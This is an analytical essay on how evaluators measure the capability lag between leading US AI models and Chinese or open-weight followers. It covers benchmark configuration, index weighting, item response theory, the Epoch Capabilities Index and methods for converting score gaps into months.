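Even simple tests have no standard form. Epoch AI compared several programs that run GPQA Diamond and found that they word the question differently and use different default temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words). Agent tests can also differ in the software that gives the model tools and feeds back the results. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's o1 results in programming tests varied widely depending on that software.

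CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other evaluators. CAISI attributes this to differences in the prompt, the agent software and the token budget, so its score for a Chinese model should not be compared with another evaluator's score for an American model.

A token budget caps how much work a model can do on a task. CAISI allows 500,000 weighted tokens for each SWE-Bench Verified task and a million for each PortBench task, and counts them as follows:

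weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The last term is there because an agent usually rereads the whole conversation at every step. Suppose it writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 distinct ones, but rereading brings the total it reads to 10 million. It has used 100,000 + 46,000 + 200,000 = 346,000 weighted tokens, which is within the smaller budget. A model that reasons at greater length will reach the limit sooner. scaling01 considers Kimi K3's reasoning less efficient than that of US models. If that is right, the measured gap would be wider under a tight budget than under a generous one.

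Whoever runs an open-weight model can store its parameters with fewer bits each, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit format, FP8, instead of the original 16-bit one, because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to customers. To check that the lower precision had not degraded the model, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, and reproduced the results. Any evaluator of an open model can run the same check, which would also catch many of the hosting faults that may have affected the private benchmarks.

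Safety filters can also affect the measured gap. CAISI measured the capabilities of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The public versions have those safeguards switched on. CAISI's cyber results therefore show how far GLM-5.2 trails what US companies have built, and the gap may be smaller for what ordinary customers can get from those companies.

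### Tests of real work

Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can mark, but few jobs do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to paid work in *Remote Labor Index*. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including design, architecture and video animation. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index* reports that 230 of the projects are kept private.

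When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six of the 240. A test that hard separates models as poorly as a saturated one, because one project can change the ranking. By July 2026 the index had become more informative. Clark (2026) reports scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in *Import AI 464*.

All three models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the July results don't show how far Chinese or open-weight models trail. Cost may be one reason for the narrow selection. At Scale Labs, which helped create the index, trained experts grade every project by hand because no automated system can judge such a mixture of 3D models, videos and technical drawings.

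The evidence that followers do worse on real work is therefore indirect. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their selection of benchmarks, yet they and their coworkers at the research firm SemiAnalysis prefer Fable for daily work. They give two reasons: benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for work, and Anthropic has built better products around its model. Only the first reason is about the model's ability. They saw the same mismatch between two American models when GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests without giving users a better experience.

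The 17-benchmark study speculates that the gap is even wider on real tasks than on private benchmarks, because large closed developers have more business customers to learn from and focus relatively less on test scores. The results from SWE-Marathon and the teamwork test fit this view, since open models fell furthest behind on very long tasks and on tasks that call for initiative. On the teamwork tasks that required a model to notice a need and act without being asked, open-weight models passed 16% of tests and the US flagships passed 73%.

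The Remote Labor Index might miss that weakness even if its creators tested more open models. Brand and Burnham (2026) observe in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. Employees often have to work out what needs doing before they start, and a follower could match the leader on every project in the index but still be worse at working this out.

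## Combining many test results into one scale

In spring 2026 CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. Averaging the results could show DeepSeek trailing by 20, 14 or 4 percentage points, depending only on the weight given to each benchmark. Even equal weights are not neutral, because someone chose which benchmarks to include and how finely to divide each subject.

### Weights in price indexes

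A simple price index shows the effect of such choices. Suppose households buy only tea and coffee. In year one both cost $1 a packet, and the average household buys 50 packets of each. In year two tea costs $2 and coffee still costs $1, so the household switches to 20 packets of tea and 80 of coffee.

| Basket | Cost at year-one prices | Cost at year-two prices | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one (50 tea, 50 coffee) | $100 | $150 | 50% |
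| Year two (20 tea, 80 coffee) | $100 | $120 | 20% |

The first row is a Laspeyres index, which uses the earlier basket, and the second is a Paasche index, which uses the later one. They date from 1871 and 1874, and Diewert (2021) notes that they can differ substantially. Irving Fisher's index of 1922 is their geometric mean. With p for prices, q for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the two years,

Laspeyres = Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀ = 150/100 = 1.50

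Paasche = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁ = 120/100 = 1.20

Fisher = √(1.50 × 1.20) ≈ 1.34

Averaging the two baskets makes sense because there is no reason to prefer either one. According to the *Introduction* to the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Theory*, the leading formulas, including Fisher's, give similar results in many situations but can differ significantly when some prices are missing or when prices and quantities change sharply. AI test results have both problems, because most models have scores on only a few of the available tests and scores can double within a year.

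### Whose tasks to count

The mix of tasks in an AI index corresponds to the basket of goods in a price index. Suppose a leader scores 80 on coding and 85 on math, while a follower scores 50 and 90. Customers use the leader's model mainly for coding and the follower's mainly for math.

| Weights | Leader | Follower | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's customers (80% coding, 20% math) | 81 | 58 | 23 |
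| Follower's customers (20% coding, 80% math) | 84 | 82 | 2 |

Both gaps are correct for the customers they describe. A compromise in Fisher's spirit would average them to 12.5 points, which describes neither group.

Comparisons between countries have a similar problem, but the bias runs the other way. *Calculating and publishing additive ICP results*, a World Bank presentation, explains that when a richer country is compared with a poorer one, using either country's prices overvalues the other. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect. People buy more of what is cheap where they live, so a country's own prices put a low value on the things it has in abundance. Weights based on a developer's customers instead favor that developer, because people tend to bring it the work its models do well.

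The European Union's accounting rules require a Fisher index for comparisons of two countries, but AI evaluators have no such rule. According to *Interspatial Price and Volume Indices*, the EU requires this index because, when two economies differ a lot, the result would otherwise depend too much on which country's weights the statistician picked.

They could at least base their weights on what people use models for. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from almost every major developer. Programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter sorts by use. But its customers are mostly software developers who like to be able to switch models, and what they buy depends partly on what today's models are good at. An index with these weights would give little information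 about work that no model can yet do.

### Tests that an index should pass

Economists also judge an index formula by whether it has sensible properties, called tests. Diewert (2021), in *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, warns that experts disagree about which tests matter most, so this approach can also produce more than one "best" formula. Three of the tests carry over well to AI.

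The identity test requires that if no price changes, the index doesn't change either. For AI, a model that hasn't changed should keep its score. The units test requires that the result be the same whether the statistician records tea by the pound or by the kilogram. The circularity test concerns comparisons among three periods (or countries, or models). *The tests*, an online guide to price indexes, gives the condition in a form equivalent to

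I(0→2) = I(0→1) × I(1→2)

The change from year 0 to year 2 should be the same whether the statistician measures it directly or combines the change from year 0 to year 1 with the change from year 1 to year 2. Diewert notes that only a few formulas pass this test, and Fisher's does not.

AI comparisons fail the circularity test whenever people compare each pair of models on whatever tests the two share. Suppose model X beats Y by 10 points on a coding test, Y beats Z by 5 on a math test, and X beats Z by 30 on a science test, and each pair shares only that one test. X then leads Z by 30 points when compared directly, but by 15 when we add X's lead over Y to Y's lead over Z. Such inconsistencies can easily arise when developers choose which results to publish. An index that gives every model a single number avoids the problem, because the gaps from X to Y and from Y to Z must add up to the gap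 from X to Z.

### Weighted averages

The simplest such index is a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each s is a model's score on one benchmark, and the weights w add up to 1. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm whose list ranked Kimi K3, builds its Intelligence Index this way. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which uses nine benchmarks in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25% of the index, and each benchmark for 5% to 15%. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own to the same scores.

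One of the nine benchmarks creates a units problem. AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects that counts for 15%, produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis converts the rating with the formula

score = (Elo − 500) / 2,000

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. A lead of 100 Elo points is therefore worth 5 percentage points on this benchmark, or 0.75 points on the whole index. If the firm had divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5 points, as if AA-Briefcase counted for 30%. The chosen range acts as a second, less visible weight, and the company says it may change the range as models improve.

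The index also fails the identity test at each revision. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade some of the answers, and scores rose slightly although the tested models had not changed. Larger revisions replace tests. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, but version 5.0.1 no longer counts that test. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026), a gallery of models with their scores, marks any model without a version 5.0 score as "N/A", even if it had a score under version 4.3.2.

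These revisions are reasonable, since an index made of saturated tests would show every good model as equal. But scores from June and November are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other gives a meaningless gap. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by chain-linking the old versions, much as price statisticians do when they replace a basket of goods, and by building a separate scale from the underlying benchmark scores.

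### Item response theory

A weighted average of percentages also counts a rise from 50% to 60% as more than three times as large as a rise from 96% to 99%. This is hard to defend, because the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) increase by half in the first case, from 1 to 1.5, but about fourfold in the second, from 24 to 99. Missing results distort the average too, since leaving out a hard test raises a model's score.

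Item response theory (IRT) deals with both. It comes from psychological and educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different exams. CAISI uses the simplest version, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above. The evaluator starts with a table of which models solved which tasks, then finds the combination of abilities and difficulties that best fits it. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

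In CAISI's results, for example, GPT-5.4 mini has no score on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems. Averaging the subjects each model completed gives GPT-5.4 mini 65.3% over four subjects and DeepSeek V4 Pro 63.1% over five. But on the four subjects both completed, DeepSeek leads by 67.3% to 65.3%. DeepSeek's overall average is lower only because it includes the puzzles, where the model scored 46%. IRT adjusts for the difficulty of the tasks each model took, so CAISI rates DeepSeek higher, at 800 to GPT-5.4 mini's 749.

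IRT doesn't remove the need to choose weights. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that in the one-parameter version, if two models attempt the same tasks, their estimated abilities depend only on how many each one solved. A model that solves a hard task and fails an easy one gets the same credit as a model that does the reverse. This version therefore ranks two models that took all the same tests in the same order as an average with the same weights would. CAISI gives equal weight to each of its five subjects and to each benchmark within a subject. If it weighted every task equally instead, its 285 hacking exercises would count for nearly ten times as much as a 30-problem math test.

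### The Epoch Capabilities Index

CAISI's formula assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Epoch AI drops that assumption for the ECI, whose method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper funded by Google DeepMind. The method predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, about 145 on the ECI scale. For a model's expected score to go from 20% to 80%, its capability must rise by about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) but about 35 on WeirdML (slope 0.08). ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty,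 while WeirdML separates models over a wider range. *A benchmark is a sensor* attributes such differences to how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the benchmark is very sensitive over a narrow range. If their difficulty varies widely, it covers a wider range, but its results are noisier because it has few questions at each level.

The formula depends only on α(C − D), so adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores the same. So would doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. The data therefore can't fix the scale, which is why Epoch AI has to set two models' scores by hand. Doing so also settles the units problem, at least for differences between models. (Epoch leaves Elo-style benchmarks out of the ECI, so it doesn't need a conversion like the one for AA-Briefcase.)

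The ECI's main advantage is that it can compare models that never took the same test. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no informative test in common. Models released in between link the two. A simple example uses three invented models and two tests, each test with a slope of 1, and sets the old test's difficulty at 0.

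| | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Late model | not tested | 50% | 4 |

The middle model scores 88% on the old test, which puts its capability two units above that test's difficulty. It scores 12% on the new test, which puts it two units below that test's difficulty, so the new test's difficulty must be 4. The late model scores 50% on the new test, so its capability is also 4, four units above that of a model with which it shares no test.

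A misleading score from a linking model can distort the estimates for other models. Suppose the middle model's developer had trained it on tasks like those in the new test, and it scored 27% instead of 12%. The new test would seem to have a difficulty of 3, and the late model's estimated capability would drop to 3 even though its own score was the same. With many linking models, such errors partly cancel, unless they all run in the same direction. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where differences are informative.

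Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To see how much the choice of benchmarks mattered, they dropped some at random, 100 times. The frontier's rate of progress stayed close to the original 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that the overall trend is robust, but weaker evidence about the gap between any two developers, because dropping a benchmark that suits one of them could change the gap without changing the trend.

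They also compared benchmarks on which leading developers publish their scores with benchmarks on which they don't. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the first kind, equivalent to two to three months of frontier progress, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is an average over all models, so the effect could be larger for some developers. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI could understate how far open-weight developers trail if they train harder for public benchmarks.

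The ECI doesn't fully pass the identity test either. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so adding a model or benchmark can slightly shift the scores of models that nobody has retested. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions. CAISI's method limits this effect because each subject still counts for a fifth. Epoch doesn't fix each subject's share, so the makeup of the index depends partly on which benchmarks other people have built and run.

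### What one number leaves out

All of these scales assume a single number can describe a model's ability. The assumption works fairly well, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Ho and colleagues found that capability, difficulty and slope together account for about 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

The differences that a single scale misses follow a pattern. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the most important factor after general capability was strong coding combined with weak vision and math, which it named "Claudiness". A general index therefore underrates Claude for coding and overrates it for image analysis.

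Amin's data on 34 leading models support the same conclusion. The correlation between coding and science scores was 0.72, so differences in one account for only about half of the differences in the other. A developer's relative strengths can also change from one model to the next. DeepSeek's V2.5 scored 11 points above the overall trend on science questions for a model with its coding score, while V3.2 scored 5 points below the trend. If the scale gives each test a fixed weight, such a change can look like a gain or loss in overall ability.

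One response is to estimate several abilities at once. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) replaces the single number with four, for abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, agent work and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores far better than a one-number version. Part of the improvement probably comes from the human test-takers in the data, who find abstract puzzles easy and PhD-level science questions hard, the opposite of many AI models. The improvement might be smaller if only AI models were compared.

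The four-number version also needed much more data than was available. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. At first, repeated runs of the same calculation produced different sets of abilities that explained the data about equally well. The lab got consistent results only by adding assumptions, such as that each release in a model family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

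Epoch AI takes a simpler approach and publishes separate indexes for math, software engineering and cyber skills. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a math score of 160 and a general score of 155, which does as well on math as a typical model with a general score of 160. These indexes can show where a developer is relatively strong, but not which subject is advancing fastest, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

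### GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's results for the two models show how much combined scores depend on the weight given to each benchmark. Scores are in percent, and the second column gives each benchmark's weight if the five subjects count equally.

| Benchmark | Share | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 81 | 74 | 7 |
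| Software: PortBench | 10% | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| Science: FrontierScience | 10% | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| Science: GPQA Diamond | 10% | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 79 | 46 | 33 |
| Math: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Math: PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Math: SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 99 | 96 | 3 |

With equal subjects, the average gap is

(39 + 20.5 + 5.5 + 33 + 2) / 5 = 20 points

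If each benchmark has equal weight, the gap between the two models is 130/9, or about 14 points. Math, the subject in which the models are closest, then counts for a third of the total instead of a fifth. Leaving out CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 reduces the gap to 24/6, or 4 points.

The choice also changes DeepSeek's rank. On the six benchmarks that remain without those three, DeepSeek averages 87.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%, which is close to the parity that DeepSeek's self-reported results suggested. With all nine benchmarks and subjects weighted equally, Opus 4.6 leads by 70.7% to 63.1%.

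The case for dropping the three harder benchmarks is weak, because the math tests are saturated and the remaining average would consist largely of results that couldn't have separated the models. The case for giving two of them less weight is stronger, because cyber and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each and those two results contribute 14.4 points of the 20-point average gap. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of the tasks, using the IRT model. If the true score were ten points higher, the average gap would be 18 points.

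On CAISI's IRT scale, GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points. Every 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by three, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, which is a 93% chance. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's chance is about 7%. (CAISI labels the scores "Elo". If it uses the chess convention, in which 400 points means ten times the odds, its "3x" is rounded from 3.16 and the ratio of their odds is about 14.) Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the ratio is between about 10 and 16. That range accounts for chance in the results but not for the choice of weights.

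A factor of 12.5 in the odds of solving each task is consistent with an average gap of 20 points, because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose DeepSeek has a 90% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 5% chance for each task in the other half. With 12.5 times the odds, GPT-5.5 has a 99% chance on tasks in the first half and a 40% chance on those in the second. The averages are 47.5% and about 69%, a gap of about 22 points.

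The gap is also uneven, which the single figure of 460 doesn't show. GPT-5.5 scores 79% on both FrontierScience and ARC-AGI-2, whereas DeepSeek scores 74% on the first and 46% on the second. If the models differed only in one general ability, the follower would usually get similar scores on two benchmarks where the leader does equally well. The 28-point difference between DeepSeek's scores suggests that it is much closer to GPT-5.5 in science than in abstract reasoning.

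### The eight-month estimate and its critics

CAISI used this scale to find that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 eight months after GPT-5's release. It also plotted 35 models using results from 16 benchmarks and fitted trend lines through the leading US and Chinese models. It concluded that the US frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly the same amount.

The weights and the different groups of models being compared probably explain part of the difference from Epoch AI's four months. Epoch AI says the general ECI includes almost no cyber benchmarks, and it had to add 34 of them to build its cyber index. CAISI gives a fifth of the total weight to cyber, the area where DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by the most.

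The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised two objections to CAISI's analysis. It wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and it pointed out that the gap between the countries widens in CAISI's chart but stays roughly constant in the Artificial Analysis index. The first objection is a reason to check the analysis, but it doesn't identify an error. CAISI only partly addressed that objection by committing to its tests in advance.

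The second objection is weaker than it looks, because the two charts use different units. Suppose a leader's average score rises from 80% to 98% while a follower's rises from 70% to 88%. The gap stays at 10 percentage points, but the leader's odds of success go from 1.7 times the follower's to 6.7 times, so a scale based on odds would show the gap widening sharply. The two indexes also test different things. In June 2026, the Artificial Analysis index had no dedicated cyber test. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) recorded that index's scores early that month as 60.2 for GPT-5.5 and 51.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

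A more useful criticism, from the website Live in the Future, is that eight months is an average over subjects. The site suggests that the lag could be weeks in math and more than a year in cyber. CAISI's scores also show a larger average gap in cyber (39 points) than in math (2 points), although the math tests are too easy to show how far apart the models really are. The eight-month figure is therefore a poor guide for anyone concerned with a single subject, such as a bank worried about cyberattacks or a school choosing a math tutor.

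CAISI does not appear to have replied to these criticisms. When it published the evaluation, it said it planned to release a more detailed account of its method. Separate lags for the five subjects, or results under other weights, would show how much of the eight-month lag comes from cyber and abstract reasoning.

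## Turning a score difference into months

When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, the model scored 6.1 points below the best closed model on the ECI. Epoch AI acknowledges that an ECI value is abstract on its own. A lag in months is easier to understand, but evaluators use several rules to convert points into months. For Kimi K2.6, these rules give lags from five months to more than eight.

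Social scientists made this kind of conversion long before AI evaluators did, as in Sicherl's "time distance" between men's and women's wages. *Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2008) did the same for ten major technologies in 185 countries, calculating how many years earlier the United States had used each technology as intensively as each country did. The lags were large, often as long as the lags in income per person, and countries far behind in one technology tended to be far behind in the others. Converting everything to years allowed comparisons between technologies that have no common unit, such as telephones and electricity. AI evaluators also lack a common unit, since their results come as percentages, Elo ratings and task lengths in hours.

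### Date matching under a change of scale

Date matching means finding the date on which the leader first had a score equal to the follower's, or higher if no score is exactly equal. It uses only the order of the scores. Let g be any increasing function, which is one that always turns a higher score into a higher number. Then

leader(s) ≥ follower(t) exactly when g(leader(s)) ≥ g(follower(t))

The same date s is the earliest to satisfy each side, so the lag t − s is the same on both scales. The score gap can differ between the scales, because g(leader) − g(follower) generally does not equal leader − follower.

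The table below applies this to four models from Epoch AI's May 2026 data. The last column uses an invented scale that starts at 1 for GPT-5 and doubles with every five ECI points.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Uncertainty interval | Doubling scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 155.1–165.4 | 2.92 |
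| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | 1.25 |

Kimi K2.6 scores between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on both scales, so date matching gives the same day in November 2025 for each. But Kimi's score is 4% below GPT-5.4 Pro's on the ECI and 57% below it on the doubling scale.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI, which has risen roughly in a straight line, with the length of task that models can complete, which has grown exponentially. The essay calls the two charts "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis" and argues that neither really measures capability. If that is right, an evaluator can't say whether the leader's advantage in capability is growing in absolute terms, but can still say how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level.

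Date matching still works when the scale changes, but it may not when the tests change, because new tests can put the models in a different order. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two benchmarks to its Intelligence Index, upgraded three and removed others. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version and by 12 on the new one. Date matching could also give different answers on the two versions.

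There is some evidence that the order of models is steadier than the distances between them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a quality scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to track AI prices at equal quality. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the spacing between them, which shifted the estimated price trend by about two thirds of the reported decline. However, a lag depends on a handful of models near the frontier, and two of those can swap places without visibly changing a correlation across the whole market.

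### Three ways to date Kimi K2.6

The simplest rule is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as the follower. For Kimi K2.6 that is Gemini 3 Pro, which came out 153 days earlier, so the lag is 5.0 months.

But Gemini 3 Pro beats Kimi by almost two points, so this rule may understate Kimi's lag. An evaluator could instead count from the last frontier model that Kimi beats. If that is GPT-5, the lag is 256 days, or 8.4 months.

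But OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro between them, on 7 October 2025, and in the data behind Epoch AI's US–China estimate it raised the frontier slightly, to 150.3. The scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro moved by less than half a point between that dataset and the May 2026 one, so Kimi K2.6 almost certainly beats GPT-5 Pro too. Counting from GPT-5 Pro gives a lag of 195 days, or 6.4 months, so missing that one release would have added two months.

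The search also has to cover only models that set a record. Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released 34 days earlier, but the mini was never at the frontier, so its release date doesn't show when closed models first reached that level.

The closed frontier passed Kimi's score of 151.6 in one step, from GPT-5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, so 5.0 and 6.4 months are reasonable lower and upper figures for the lag. Drawing a straight line between the two models would give a lag between those figures, but the result would depend on the spacing of the scale and so lose the main advantage of date matching.

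A third method is to divide the score gap by the leader's rate of progress. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, the frontier gained 7.7 points in 6.9 months, or 1.12 points a month:

lag ≈ 6.1 / 1.12 ≈ 5.5 months

This agrees well with date matching, but the same calculation on the doubling scale gives 6.0 months. The result also depends on the period used to measure the rate. If the evaluator extends that period to 20 April, including the six weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro when the frontier score did not rise, the rate falls to 0.92 points a month and the lag rises to 6.7 months.

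A new model from the leader also affects the two methods' estimates differently. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, three days after Kimi K2.6 came out. The score gap rose to 7.8 points, so the lag calculated at 1.12 points a month went from 5.5 months to 6.9, while the date-matched lag increased by three days. Both results make sense. Date matching measures how long ago the leader first reached the follower's level of capability, which a new model from the leader doesn't change. Dividing the gap by a rate estimates how much work separates the follower from the leader's latest model.

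### Small errors and large jumps

Date matching is also sensitive to tiny changes in the follower's score, because the leader's best score to date rises in steps and a small change can move the match from one step to the next. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 with a score of 149.94. The first closed model to score at least that high was GPT-5, at 150.00, so the lag is 8.0 months. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point more, the match would have moved to GPT-5 Pro and the lag would have dropped to 6.0 months. A tenth of a point is well within the uncertainty in GLM-5.1's score, whose interval is nearly ten points wide.

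Applying the interval directly gives an almost useless answer for Kimi K2.6. If its score were 148.4, the bottom of the range, the first closed model to score at least that high would be GPT-5, and the lag would be 8.4 months. If its score were 159.3, the top of the range, Kimi would have been ahead of every closed model available that day.

That range is too wide because the errors in different models' scores are correlated. All the scores come from one calculation on one set of benchmarks, so an unusual benchmark that raises Kimi's score may well raise Gemini 3 Pro's too, leaving the difference between them almost unchanged.

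### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI accounted for these shared errors when it estimated the gap between open and closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in the period, it found the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available by then. It then built a new dataset by drawing benchmark scores at random from its full dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, so some scores appeared more than once and others not at all. It recalculated the ECI from this new dataset and repeated the process many times, a technique called bootstrapping.

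Each recalculation scores the open model and every past frontier model on the same resampled data. Epoch AI counted the open model as plausibly caught up with an earlier frontier model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The lag for each day is the time since the latest date whose frontier model the open model had plausibly caught up with. Epoch AI averaged these lags over all the days.

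Only the order of the two models matters within each recalculation, so this method, like date matching, does not depend on the scale. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model's main ECI estimate must be strictly higher than that of the closed model it is catching. For Kimi K2.6 on its release date, the strict version uses the last day on which the closed frontier was below 151.6. That was 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so the result is within a day of the 5.0 months found above.

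The 5% rule is generous to open models, since one that loses in 94 of every 100 recalculations still counts as level. The rule also favors models with few test results, because their scores vary more and so have a better chance of winning 5% of the time. Four months is therefore closer to the low end of a plausible range than to a best guess.

Epoch AI's figures for the score gap also fit the strict estimate of six months better than the headline estimate of four. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI found that frontier scores rose 14 points a year. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months, and the interval runs from six months to a little over nine.

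For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI instead drew one line for the best open models and one for the best closed models, then averaged the horizontal distance between them, in months, across the ECI levels that both had reached. The average was 3.5 months, which the headline gives as three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

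This earlier method also counted near misses as catching up. It counted DeepSeek-V2 as catching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. At other times the gap closed completely. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B as level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

The October average gives equal weight to every ECI point, while the May average gives equal weight to every day. If open models make no progress for three months, the May average rises throughout, but the October method has no new level to measure. The October average also depends on the scale, because stretching one part of the ECI would give the lags in that part more weight. The increase from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open models fell further behind, especially as four months is well inside the October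 interval.

Missing scores can distort either average. In October Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because recent open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b didn't have enough test results for an ECI score. The warning was correct, but because of a different model, a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3. It had no score in the October data, but by May it had 145.8, above the 142.2 of DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version. By then gpt-oss-120b also had a score, 140.8, which was below DeepSeek-R1's.

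### Lag at release and lag today

Several independent trackers use Artificial Analysis data to measure how long before an open model's release the first closed model scored at least as high. One of these, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), uses version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index and data up to 17 June 2026. It calculates a lag at release for each of the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that scored higher than every earlier open model. The shortest lag is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most recent is 3.4 months, for GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.4.

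The result for DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the two months that DeepSeek's own tests implied and far from CAISI's eight. CAISI also looked for an earlier US model of equal capability, so the difference here comes mainly from the tests and their weights rather than from how months are counted.

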